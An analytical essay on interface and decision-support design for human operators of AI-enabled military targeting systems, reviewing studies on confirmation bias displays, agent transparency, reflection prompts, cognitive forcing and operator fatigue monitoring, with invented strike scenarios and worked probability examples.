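A picture might work better than a list if lists are slow to read. Cook and Smallman (2008) tested this with 27 trainee naval analysts and reservists in *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*. According to Chuanromanee and Metoyer's *A Crowdsourced Study of Visual Strategies for Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, participants read a hypothesis and eight pieces of evidence, each with a rating from 1 (least supportive) to 7 (most supportive). They then chose the four most useful pieces for evaluating the hypothesis and ranked them.

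Cook and Smallman had balanced the evidence, so an unbiased analyst should have chosen about equally from both sides. The analysts chose too much confirming evidence in every condition, but they chose less of it when a chart spread the items along a horizontal axis than when they read the items as plain text. Seeing other analysts' ratings made no significant difference. Even with the chart, the analysts tended to rank the most supportive evidence as the most important.

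Chuanromanee and Metoyer adapted the task for 540 online workers, all college graduates, who judged whether a book proposal was strong or weak. They measured bias by the average rating of the evidence people chose, giving more weight to items ranked higher. A score of 4 is neutral.

| Display | Average rating of chosen evidence |
|---|---|
| Text only | 4.90 |
| Colour for every rating | 4.77 |
| Radar chart | 4.74 |
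| Small bars beside each item | 5.04 |
| Slider showing which way the person's choices leaned | 4.66 |
| Highlighting on contrary evidence only | 4.54 |

Only the highlighting made a statistically significant difference, reducing the distance from neutral by 40 per cent (p ≈ 0.01). This evidence is only moderately convincing because the researchers compared five displays with plain text. The slider is the most relevant to making influences visible, because it showed people something about their own thinking, but its apparent benefit could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

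Both experiments used balanced evidence, so anything that pushed people away from the hypothesis looked like an improvement. Real evidence is often lopsided. If nine reliable reports out of ten pointed to a launcher, highlighting the tenth might make an analyst too doubtful.

The orientation of a table can affect confirmation bias. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, intelligence analysts check each piece of evidence against every explanation they are considering. Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested different layouts for this information with 161 people in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*. Participants showed less confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, but the technique's usual layout, which is the reverse, gave no such benefit. The result is surprising, and someone should repeat the study before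 designers rely on it.

Commercial software already offers similar features. Uncharted Software's *Argument Mapper*, for example, marks assumptions and gaps as separate items in a diagram of an argument. The company says it built the product to address confirmation bias and several other biases, but this statement is not test evidence that the product reduces them.

### Keeping the words "possible child"

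All these displays start with evidence that someone has already put into words, and the words can change as people pass them on. At Uruzgan, people first described as possible children were later described as adolescents. In the invented exchange below, the description changes again.

| Time | Speaker | Words | Had the speaker looked again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:10 | Image analyst | "Possible child by the second vehicle" | Yes, for three seconds |
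| 06:12 | Drone crew | "Adolescent by the second vehicle" | No |
| 06:15 | Radio operator | "One military-aged male" | No |
| 06:16 | Image analyst | "I still think that's a child" | Yes, on a replay |

If the commander's screen shows only the label from the radio report, the commander sees "military-aged male", although neither of the people who changed the description had any new evidence. Listeners may take the new label to mean a fighter, but a man's age does not make him a lawful target.

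A provenance display would add each new version of a report to the record without overwriting the earlier ones. It would need to keep the original words, the speaker, the time and a link to the video. For each later edit, it would need to record who made it and whether that person had seen something new or only reworded the report. Any disagreement should stay attached to the label. The commander's screen might then read: "Military-aged male (radio, 06:15). First reported as possible child (analyst, 06:10). No new observation since. Analyst disagrees (06:16)."

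The first description of a person is not always right. If another analyst changes it after getting a better angle and seeing a beard, the record should show that the change had a good reason.

Small losses add up along a reporting chain. If four people relay a report and each keeps the word "possible" nine times out of ten, about a third of such reports will reach the commander without it.

*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020) describes software for tracking such changes among human and machine analysts. The software uses PROV-O, a standard vocabulary, to record who or what produced an item and from which sources. It also records the contributors' appraisals and the links between evidence and conclusions. Users can reject a source and see how confidence in the conclusions changes. In the invented truck strike, rejecting the source's report would have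 lowered the analyst's estimate, showing the commander that the estimate already included the report. The paper demonstrates the software in an analysis scenario but does not show that analysts make fewer mistakes with it.

Armed forces would face practical problems with such a record. Much of the talk before a strike is spoken, so someone would have to transcribe it or link the audio to the target's file. Analysts might also voice fewer doubts if the system stored each one under their name. And the record has to reach the person deciding, which is hard if the systems aren't linked, as officials reported of Minab.

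### Chen's three levels of agent transparency

A machine can also pass on a label without the reasons for it, as the Patriot battery's computer did in 2003. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed three levels of information that a machine should give its operator. They based the levels on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which Puscas summarises as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

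| Level | What the machine shows | Example from the invented strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing and its goal | Tracking the truck as a possible launcher |
| 2 | Why | The load has the shape of a launcher, and the database lists the compound as military |
| 3 | What it expects, and how sure it is | The truck will probably leave within ten minutes; 70 per cent confidence in the label |

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, including Chen, tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a simulated team of uncrewed vehicles, and software recommended a best plan and a backup for each mission. The first choice was wrong in three of eight missions because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better as the display gave more levels, with no increase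 in workload or response time. They also trusted the software more, even though it was wrong just as often at every level.

The experiment suited transparency well because the operators had information the software lacked, so seeing its reasons let them work out what it had overlooked. At Minab, reading that the database listed the site as military would not have helped an operator who had no other information about the building, but seeing the date of the entry might have.

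Showing dates can cause problems too. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a simulated convoy while software recommended route changes. People who saw the software's reasons were less likely to accept bad recommendations, but when the display also gave the age of the report behind each recommendation, people became more complacent again. The researchers blamed ambiguity. Someone who learns that a report is an hour old still has to work out what that means for the road ahead. For a building, "nobody has checked this entry against imagery since 2019" would probably be more useful than a date alone.

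### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help people find a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues showed 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check sources and contradictions, but a fluent explanation without them may just sound competent.

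Longer explanations can have a similar effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that they increased people's confidence in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People judged the model more accurately when its wording reflected its actual confidence, so some ways of showing uncertainty help.

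Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and could stay there after the AI stopped taking part. Immediate feedback on whether each decision was right weakened the effect, but operators who approve strikes rarely get such feedback. If they respond the same way, a targeting system that displays too much confidence could leave them overconfident even in cases they judge alone.

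None of these three experiments involved weapons or soldiers. The closest military evidence is the West Point study, in which cadets responded to the label "well tested" even though it contained no information about accuracy. A confidence score might influence operators in the same way, whether or not it is reliable.

A score that was accurate in testing can mislead when armed forces use the software in a new place. Suppose half the trucks in the test carried launchers, and the software was right in 70 per cent of the cases where it showed "launcher, 70 per cent". In that test, launchers were 7/3 times as likely as harmless loads to produce a picture with this score. In the district of the invented strike, only one truck in ten carries a launcher, so the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 7/3 gives about 0.26, or a probability of 21 per cent. A screen that still shows 70 per cent greatly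 overstates the probability. Designers would have to show what share of the district's trucks the score assumes are carrying launchers, or recalculate the score using local figures.

### Clutter, time and the operator's own assumptions

Adding all this information to one screen would complicate its use, and Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain AI can compromise human control in this way. Simplifying the display isn't always the answer. A 2012 US directive requires interfaces for autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators", but Puscas cautions against treating this as a demand for simplicity. Many of the specialists Puscas cites think that a simpler screen only hides the system's complexity from its users. The display on the *Vincennes* hid complexity in this way by showing an air corridor as a single line.

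How much a display should show depends partly on how long operators have. A Patriot crew with one minute could take in only a short warning. The people watching the convoy at Uruzgan had hours, enough time to review a full list of assumptions more than once. The TADMUS officers' habits suggest that even experts will give a list little attention in a fast engagement.

Operators also need information about the surroundings that no explanation of an algorithm can supply. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, urged armed forces to invest in detailed digital models of the civilian environment and update them in real time. This recommendation is untested, but it addresses a gap, since a display can fully explain how a targeting system reached its output even when the system has no record of a school. Conroy also argued that people had meticulously planned some of the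 most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians, using software that worked as they intended. A better display can't prevent harm when a commander sees that civilians are present and attacks anyway.

The displays tested so far mostly show recorded evidence or the machine's reasoning, which may not include the operator's own assumptions. On the *Vincennes*, a list of the assumptions behind the computer's assessment would not have shown that the petty officer calling out the altitude expected an attack, because nobody had entered that expectation. Chuanromanee and Metoyer's slider came closest to showing people their own leanings, but it worked only because participants first had to select and rank their evidence. Operators in a combat centre seldom write down their assumptions, so software would usually have to interrupt them to ask.

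## Can software make operators question their own judgement?

Researchers have built a few programs that interrupt people and are meant to make them question their own judgement. Some are reflection machines, which prompt the user with questions after they have decided. Others use cognitive forcing, which interrupts the user before they accept any advice. Most of the people who tried these programs were students or members of the public. Five were police officers, and none were soldiers or faced a decision to kill.

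### How a reflection machine chooses its question

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands published an early prototype in 2022. The user reads a medical or legal case with four possible answers. In one case, a patient has a cough, and the possible causes are lung cancer, an infection, acid reflux and a side effect of a medicine. The user sees which answer a decision-support system recommends, then picks an answer. The prototype then shows a single question, and the user can keep or change the answer.

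To choose the question, the program uses the case description, the recommendation, the user's answer, and a table that links each possible answer to its typical features. Each feature has one score in the table and another in the case, which is negative if the case description rules the feature out. The program then calculates its confidence in the user's answer:

Confidence = 1 − (sum of the differences between scores) / (2 × number of features)

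In a hypothetical version for the invented truck strike, a commander has accepted the label "launcher". In the table, a launcher usually comes with a long tube (0.9), armed guards (0.6) and camouflage (0.5). The case scores 0.9 for the tube, but −0.7 for guards and −0.5 for camouflage because the analysts looked for both and saw neither. The differences between the table and the case are 0, 1.3 and 1.0, so the confidence is about 62 per cent.

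The program also weights each feature so that the worst mismatch is most likely to become the question. Here the commander might see "Did you consider the following: no guards?" A question has to score below 25 per cent, the chance of guessing right among four answers. The researchers considered a question that failed this test no better than asking "Are you sure?"

Whether the program questions a user depends on what it compares the user's answer with. One module compares it with the machine's recommendation and shows a question only if the two differ, so it would have shown none when the Patriot crew accepted a false missile warning. Questioning only people who disagree with the machine could make automation bias worse.

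Another module compares the answer with the case, so it can also prompt someone who agrees with the machine to reconsider. In the team's simulations, about nine tenths of this module's scores fell below the threshold, compared with a fifth for the first module. But the researchers had written each case to include signs pointing to all four answers, so almost any answer would have looked doubtful.

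The simulations also used random strengths for the links between answers and features. They therefore show that a program can produce varied questions from very little data, but not that the questions are good. A pilot with 20 people found no clear trend in how much control they felt over their decisions.

### A back-pain clinic and ten types of question

*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes how a version for doctors might work. Its example is a 40-year-old man whose back pain spread to his legs when he walked and eased when he rested. A decision-support tool estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28 per cent, and he went into a non-surgical programme. The pain persisted. A physiotherapist then suggested spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, and a scan confirmed it. Three months after surgery, he had no symptoms.

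Like the physiotherapist, the proposed software would raise the other possibility. It would look for the weakest evidence for the doctor's choice, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and any missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation. For the truck, these might be the shape of the load, a building site next door, and a view from another angle, respectively.

This version was still hypothetical in 2023. The example may also make it look better than it is, because we already know the right diagnosis. The physiotherapist thought of stenosis unprompted, but the software could ask about it only if someone had included it.

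*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) sorts such questions into ten types to help designers write them. Some are about the machine, such as whether its training data cover cases like the current one. Others are about the facts of the case, the alternatives, the consequences, or the assumptions of the person deciding. A surgeon, an orthopaedics researcher and three education researchers gave informal feedback and thought the questions relevant. One of the medical advisers pointed out that it is difficult to ask about facts missing from the data. At Minab, for example, questions drawn from the outdated database might never have mentioned a school.

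Fischer and colleagues leave testing how the questions affect decisions to future work, and the medical research they cite is mixed. It suggests that prompting doctors to reflect works better than other aids to thinking, such as checklists. In one study, though, physicians who were shown the evidence for and against a decision became more confident but little more accurate in their diagnoses. The same effect would make a commander more dangerous.

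### Police officers in a simulated search

The test closest to a decision about force is in a bachelor's thesis, *The Functional Preference of Policemen when Using a Reflection Machine* (Venhuizen, 2022). It studied preventive frisking, in which Dutch police search people for weapons in a designated area. Nine students and five police officers watched short clips of pedestrians and decided whether to search a highlighted person. In most cases a question or notice then appeared, and they could change their decision.

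Venhuizen used three types of prompt: questions about how certain participants were, facts about the local population, and feedback on the participants' own record, such as the percentage of people they had chosen to search so far. Such feedback is a simple way for software to signal a possible bias, though a high percentage doesn't prove one, because the people in the clips may really have looked suspicious.

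Both groups ranked the questions about certainty as the most relevant. The officers gave "Are you sure?" an average of 5.2 out of 7. The ranking measures how people experienced the prompts, not whether they searched the right pedestrians, since nobody knew who in the clips was armed. Venhuizen suggests that people may have liked these questions because the questions made them more confident in what they already thought. If so, the most popular prompt could strengthen confirmation bias.

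The officers saw about 90 prompts in total but, by Venhuizen's count, changed an answer only four times, once probably because of a misunderstanding. In another case, an officer who had decided not to search someone reversed the decision after reading that 95 per cent of weapon carriers in the area were carrying luggage.

That statistic sounds more incriminating than it is. The experiment's figures were invented. Participants had heard that 70 per cent of the population owned a weapon, and another notice said that 90 per cent of all passers-by had luggage. If all three figures describe the same people, seeing luggage raises the chance that someone has a weapon only from 70 to 74 per cent. The prompt was supposed to make the officer reflect, but it may have been a new source of error.

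A prompt can also make someone doubt a correct judgement. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, a robot that disagreed at random led many participants to abandon correct answers, and some people may interpret a question as disagreement. Suppose commanders are right in 95 of 100 decisions, and a question makes them correct two of the five mistakes but reverse five of the right decisions, leaving them right in only 92. That could still be an improvement if most of the new mistakes were strikes wrongly called off and the corrected ones were strikes on civilians. Researchers therefore need to count changes in both directions and assess the consequences of each.

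### Thinking before accepting advice

Cognitive forcing has better experimental support than reflection machines. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) gave 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong.

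The researchers tested three kinds of forcing. Some participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

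Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others, so a design that works on average may do little for some operators.

A more recent experiment applied cognitive forcing to longer AI outputs. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used AI for writing tasks. The software produced a plan and a draft, and three of the four groups had to answer questions about the plan before reviewing the draft. One group looked for the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, the third did both, and the fourth did neither.

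The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit and may have been worse than doing one. The TADMUS panel also listed assumptions, so this result gives some indirect support to that part of its design, although reviewing a draft is very different from judging a radar track.

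In both experiments, the designs people preferred were not the ones that worked best. Military testers who choose an interface by asking officers which one they like could therefore pick the wrong one. This is also a reason to be cautious about the TADMUS officers' opinion that the list of assumptions helped them.

### Software advocates for safety, ethics and the rules

*Runtime Advocates* (Hernandez and Cleland-Huang, 2025) describes a system for people supervising small drones in emergencies, not for people operating weapons. A language model plays three advisers, called the Safety Controller, the Ethical Governor and the Regulatory Auditor. Each has its own concern, so the system can raise more than one at a time.

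The software monitors the drone, the weather and the mission. When something important changes, the language model selects the relevant advisers, writes each one's advice based on the standards for its role, and summarises it for the operator. If the wind rises to 22 miles an hour, for example, the Safety Controller might advise flying lower and slower while the others add nothing.

The researchers refined the prototype on 15 simulated situations and then tested it on three new ones that two drone experts helped devise. They checked whether the right advisers appeared and whether the advice was relevant. No operators tested the prototype, and the researchers say they cannot yet claim it is useful to operators.

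The advice sometimes conflicted. In one situation, the Ethical Governor recommended turning the cameras off, while the Regulatory Auditor recommended recording. In the search for a missing person near a prison, the Ethical Governor recommended both steering the camera away from the prison and increasing the sensor sweeps. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang see the first conflict as a strength because it shows the operator a real trade-off between protecting privacy and keeping a record. That is reasonable if the operator has time to resolve the conflict, but in another test all three advisers offered advice when the drone had five minutes of battery left.

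For a strike, one adviser might speak for the mission, one for the civilians nearby and one for the law. They would seem independent, but all three would come from the same language model and use the same data, so one outdated database entry could mislead them all. A commander who saw them agree might mistake this for three separate confirmations, like the commander in the earlier example who counted one report twice. A human team assigned to challenge the plan might at least have other sources.

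### A strike approval with 90 seconds left

Suppose a truck at the walled compound will reach a crowded town unless the commander approves a strike within 90 seconds. Software has labelled the truck's load a launcher because of its shape. In the timetable below, the commander gives an answer before getting advice, as in the meal experiment, and also gets one question about an assumption, as in the writing experiment. The timings are invented because none of these experiments timed commanders.

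| Seconds left | What the screen shows | What the commander does |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 75 | Live video and the latest reports, without the software's label | Records "launcher", "harmless" or "unsure" |
| 75 to 65 | The label "launcher", based on shape alone | Compares it with the recorded answer |
| 65 to 55 | "What else has this shape?" | Thinks of pipes and asks the crew for a side view |
| 55 to 25 | Video from the new angle | Looks at the load and for people nearby |
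| 25 to 10 | The choice to approve or hold | Decides |
| 10 to 0 | Live video only | Leaves the crew free to watch for a reason to stop |

The question is useful because it gives the commander something to check, which the quicker "Are you sure?" would not have done. If the side view shows a stack of drainpipes, the commander has a good reason to hold fire. If it shows nothing new, the commander at least knows that the label still depends on a single shape.

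Operators have time for one such check, but not for a discussion. A 30-second delay like the one in the meal experiment would take a third of the available time, so it makes sense only if operators use the delay to examine the evidence. Adding a "what if" question would take more time, and the writing experiment gives little reason to expect that it would help.

### The same approval with 10 seconds left

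With 10 seconds left, almost all of this becomes impossible. At about four words a second, a commander needs three seconds to read a 12-word question. Any question that requires a new camera angle, a database search or a colleague's opinion will come too late. The next table lists some of Fischer and colleagues' types of question, with estimates of when a commander could still use them.

| Question about the truck | 90 seconds | 10 seconds |
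|---|---|---|
| Is anyone beside it now? | Yes | Yes, if the camera is already on it |
| What else could the load be? | Yes | No |
| Which assumption matters most? | Yes, for one assumption | No |
| Who else could the blast reach? | Yes, if someone has already mapped the area | Only if the answer is already on the screen |
| Did the software learn from trucks like this one? | No, ask before the mission | No |
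| At what confidence level does it show a label? | No, ask before the mission | No |

Software can ask "Are you sure?" in the final 10 seconds before a strike, but most people who have just decided will answer yes. Designers would do better to have the software ask the commander before the mission what would make the strike unacceptable. If the answer is "a child near the truck", the crew only has to look for a child in the final seconds.

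Designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers in time. When a person is in the loop, the weapon can hold fire if no answer comes. When a person is only on the loop and has 10 seconds to veto an attack, a question may use up the time needed to stop it. Making every weapon hold fire by default would solve that problem but could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, as the deaths aboard the *Stark* show.

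### Holland Michel's case for "mindful" control

A more ambitious approach would make self-questioning part of the standard for human control. Arthur Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, argues that diplomats should replace "meaningful" human control with "mindful" human control. He finds "meaningful" too vague, because some people take it to require a hand on the trigger while others would say an engineer exercised it by writing the targeting code years earlier. He also finds it too passive, since an armed force can install an off switch and name a responsible commander without anyone thinking hard about a particular attack.

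Holland Michel describes a mindful operator as someone who is present, conscious and undistracted, and who judges each case deliberately. This depends on metacognition, or awareness of one's own state of mind. Such operators would consider whether prejudice was affecting how they saw a target, and would recognise when they were too tired or stressed to decide well. He also wants investigators to use mindfulness as a standard after an incident, asking whether the operator paid attention and whether they trusted or dismissed the machine uncritically.

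The idea usefully directs attention to how people use the control they formally have. It would also limit how fast people could decide. Holland Michel writes that "It is impossible to rush a mindful act." If he is right, few decisions made in 10 seconds would qualify, and states that rely on fast missile defences would probably reject the standard or interpret it so loosely that it became as vague as the old one. He calls mindfulness measurable but doesn't propose a measure. Investigators can find out how long an operator looked at a screen, but they can't easily tell whether the operator's mind wandered. They might also blame an inattentive operator for a failure that began elsewhere. The Patriot crew had followed their training, and being more mindful would not have given them the missing identification codes.

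### Knowing about a bias

Holland Michel's proposal depends partly on people noticing their own biases, which they find difficult. Venhuizen cites work by Pronin, Lin and Ross on the bias blind spot, the tendency to recognise how bias affects other people's decisions but not one's own. One student in the frisking experiment said that the prompts "shook me awake" to a personal bias, but the experiment did not show that this student made better choices afterwards.

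According to Buçinca and colleagues, studies of clinical diagnosis indicate that intervening when doctors make a decision improves accuracy more than teaching them about biases beforehand. This counts against relying on awareness alone, but it supports one of Holland Michel's own suggestions, that an interface could require operators to check other sources for civilians near a target before they can approve an autonomous attack. Operators can carry out that check even if they are unaware of being biased.

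He also says a growing body of research shows that heavy AI use weakens metacognition, but he names no study. If it does, after months of working with targeting software an operator would be familiar with it but worse at noticing influences on their judgement.

### Answering the same prompt every day

A required check may also lose its effect with repetition. The Radboud team warned that people could get used to similar questions and respond to them less. In the frisking experiment, most participants were neutral about the number of prompts or wanted more, but each took part only once. One officer at first objected that police training had taught him not to depart too far from his first thought. These studies don't show how people would respond after a month of daily use.

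In a real operation, a software prompt after every decision would encourage commanders to answer out of habit, because people who nearly always find nothing wrong have good reason to stop reading closely. If commanders are right in 95 of 100 decisions, 19 out of 20 questions will interrupt a correct decision. At the rate the Pentagon reported for the Iran war, one question per target would have meant about 340 questions a day across the force.

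The team suggested questioning users only when they seem not to have thought enough, such as when they accept a recommendation very quickly. That would mean fewer prompts, but speed doesn't always show a lack of thought. An experienced analyst may be fast because the image is clear, and a hurried one could learn to wait a few seconds before clicking. Designers could also vary the wording and save questions for cases where the evidence conflicts. They would still need a trial lasting weeks, with known errors planted among routine cases, to see whether operators keep catching the errors.

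### Reasons the software cannot see

A reflection machine receives a person's answer but usually not the reason for it. The prototype can point out that a truck has no guards, but it can't determine whether the commander chose "launcher" because of the evidence or because a colonel was waiting. Haselager and colleagues would let their version also use a doctor's reaction time and past decisions, but these clues to the doctor's thinking fit many explanations.

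Asking for a reason only partly solves this. The commander may sincerely cite the shape of the load and never realise that the colonel's presence influenced the decision. Typing a respectable reason could even make the commander more committed to it.

A prompt should usually question the evidence rather than the person's motives. A commander can check the statement "This label depends on one image", but "You may be giving in to pressure" is only a guess, is hard to act on and may sound like an accusation. One student in the frisking experiment said the notices seemed to assume prejudice about ethnicity or age. The student thought the assumption was probably correct but didn't like reading it.

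## Should the system monitor the operator's condition?

Operator-state monitoring might detect that a commander is exhausted, but it can't detect why the commander chose "launcher". It would be useful mainly because tired people judge their own condition badly. In an experiment by the sleep researcher Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, healthy adults who slept six hours or less a night for two weeks kept getting worse at tests of attention and memory, but their ratings of their own sleepiness rose early on and then barely changed.

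Drone crews are obvious candidates for monitoring. Wohleber and colleagues (2019) write in *Vigilance and Automation* that monotonous missions leave operators of military drones tired, bored and easily distracted. They cite an experiment in which people got worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated task that lasted only 32 minutes. But most of the evidence on sensors that monitor operators comes from laboratories, simulators and civilian workplaces. A few studies tested soldiers or military pilots, but not while they were deciding whether to kill.

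### What the signals measure

*Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) reviews the body signals that researchers use to estimate workload. The table combines the review's account of eye, heart, brain and skin signals with two simpler measures of fatigue.

| Signal | What usually happens | What else affects it |
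|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Pupils widen as a task gets harder; blinking drops during demanding visual work and rises again with fatigue | Lighting, the screen, where the person is looking |
| Heart | It beats faster and more evenly under load | Movement, heat, breathing, emotion |
| Brain waves | Slow "theta" waves at the front of the head get stronger under load | Movement, muscle activity |
| Skin | It conducts electricity better as arousal makes people sweat | Heat, exertion, emotion |
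| Response times | Tired people respond more slowly and miss more signals | Difficulty of the task, caution, distraction |
| Duty hours | Fatigue becomes more likely as hours awake add up | Quality of sleep, time of day, the person |

Duty hours are the easiest measure to record, but they show how long an operator has worked, not how tired the operator is. Response times are a more direct measure, because slow responses are themselves a form of impairment. However, an operator watching an empty road has little to respond to, and a separate button-pressing test would interrupt the watch.

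Brain waves have the most direct link to workload, but they are hard to record from someone who moves around. Even in good conditions, readings from easy and hard tasks overlap. Alsanousi and Prabhu cite meta-analyses in which high workload raised theta waves by 0.68 standard deviations and widened pupils by 0.72. If the readings follow bell curves, a random reading from a hard task would exceed a random reading from an easy one only about 69 per cent of the time. Brain activity may also fall when workload becomes extreme, so an idle operator and an overwhelmed one could produce similar readings.

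Heart signals are also harder to interpret in highly trained operators, the people armed forces would most often want to monitor. *Perceived workload and heart rate variability in elite military pilots* cites earlier research which found that pilots can feel a heavier workload without a matching change in their heartbeat, particularly if they are highly trained.

### Accuracy outside the laboratory

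Some laboratory results look almost perfect. Alsanousi and Prabhu describe a system that combined muscle, skin and eye signals to predict the difficulty of a flight task, with an AUC of 0.998. For workload, AUC is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen high-load moment above a randomly chosen low-load one, so guessing gives 0.5. But many of the studies they reviewed tested only a few dozen people, often students or trainees, and full field trials were rare.

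Accuracy drops when the task changes. In *REVELIO* (2025), pupil size scored 0.80 on a memory task but 0.65 in driving, where eye movements scored 0.78. Combining eye tracking with body signals usually worked best, but models trained on one kind of task still did worse on others. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026), which used data from air traffic controllers among others, notes that brain signals also vary widely between people, even under identical workload.

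Researchers have mostly developed fatigue detectors on people they had deliberately worn out. *Deep Learning-Based Fatigue Monitoring in Natural Environments* questions whether those results apply to the milder tiredness of ordinary life. An analyst near the end of a shift may be tired enough to misread a picture but much less tired than those volunteers.

Stress detection has the clearest evidence from daily life, and it is discouraging. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviewed 34 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found possible data leakage in 19 of them. Leakage can happen when readings from the same person appear in both the training data and the test data, so that a model scores well by recognising the person instead of the stress. Two studies reported 100 per cent accuracy, but neither had more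 than 17 participants. In the four studies that had more than 70 participants, reported accuracy and showed no obvious leakage, accuracy ranged from 51 to 74 per cent. Most of the reviewed models sorted stress into two levels, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

One of the 34 studies followed 73 Dutch military personnel for eight weeks. The length of the previous night's sleep, measured by a smartwatch, explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in how stressed they said they were on waking. A measure of one state can therefore be a poor guide to another. Sleep may still have mattered to their work, since a tired soldier may not feel stressed.

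The studies in the review also trained and tested their models against people's own reports, so they can't show that a sensor judges a person's condition better than the person does. That advantage would be the main reason for wanting a sensor.

### How many alerts would be right?

Even a fairly accurate detector of impairment would raise many false alarms, because most operators are fit for work most of the time. Suppose software checks drone operators once an hour, and they are impaired in 50 of 1,000 checks. If the software catches 80 per cent of the impaired cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, it gives 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of its alerts are correct. It also misses 10 impaired cases.

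That invented detector would be better than the ones in *REVELIO*. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, its AUC would be about 0.93. A detector with an AUC of 0.78, like the one using eye movements in driving, would catch about 42 per cent of the impaired hours if it wrongly flagged the same share of unimpaired hours as the invented one.

| Case | Impaired hours in 1,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
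|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented detector | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| A detector with an AUC of 0.78 | 50 | 21 | 95 | 18% |
| The invented detector, late in a long shift | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |

In the late-shift case, operators are impaired in 20 per cent of the hours, which makes the same detector much more useful. Designers could therefore combine a body signal with the number of hours an operator has been on duty, and require stronger evidence from the signal early in a shift than in hour eleven.

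### Telling the operator, telling a supervisor or changing the task

A false alert does little harm if only the operator sees it, since the operator can take a break or look at the image again. But the alert "You may be impaired" is easy to dismiss, especially for someone who feels fine and knows that most alerts are wrong. A more specific alert, such as "You have been on shift for eleven hours and missed three of the last ten test signals", gives the operator something to check, as a self-questioning prompt about the evidence does.

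A supervisor can send in a replacement, which the operator often can't do. But a supervisor who acts on a false alert takes a fit operator off the job, perhaps in the middle of a strike that the replacement doesn't understand. Supervisors also get tired, and a system that monitors only the crew would not detect fatigue in a commander who has been awake for 20 hours.

The most ambitious use of monitoring is adaptive aiding, in which the system changes the task automatically. One controlled experiment tested this on people supervising several uncrewed vehicles under a heavy workload. It compared no automated help, constant help, and help that came on only when a person's accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. Both kinds of help improved accuracy and situational awareness and reduced workload, but help triggered by low accuracy improved accuracy and reduced workload more than constant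 help did.

This supports adaptive aiding but not body sensors, because the trigger was task performance. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* also treats performance as a practical trigger, since researchers find it hard to define "too much" workload precisely. In targeting, however, the system seldom has the right answer to compare with the operator's, so designers would have to plant test items among the real ones and make sure that nobody could ever fire at a test item.

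US Army researchers tested two ways of giving such help. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once, which involved warning lights, radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. When their estimated workload got too high, software either offered to take over a task or took it over without asking. The software calculated workload from the tasks themselves, because the researchers considered it currently infeasible to turn noisy body signals into reliable actions.

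The aviators understood the situation better, and relied on the software more appropriately, when they could choose whether to hand over a task. Displays that explained what the software was doing and why increased their workload, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Showing reasons added no workload in the experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, but those reasons helped people choose between plans, whereas the aviators had to read the explanations while doing four other jobs. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing such explanations selectively or on request.

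The choice of task matters even more for weapons. Software could take over fuel management from a tired operator without gaining any authority over the missile. This avoids the danger in Lyons's suggestion that a robot might take control from a fatigued human. Afergan (2014) added two other precautions in a simulator for planning drone routes. The system adapted only when it was highly confident about the user's state, and it changed only things the user had no reason to watch. These precautions would reduce harm from false readings, but a cautious system would also leave more overloaded operators without help.

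### Why social pressure is harder to sense

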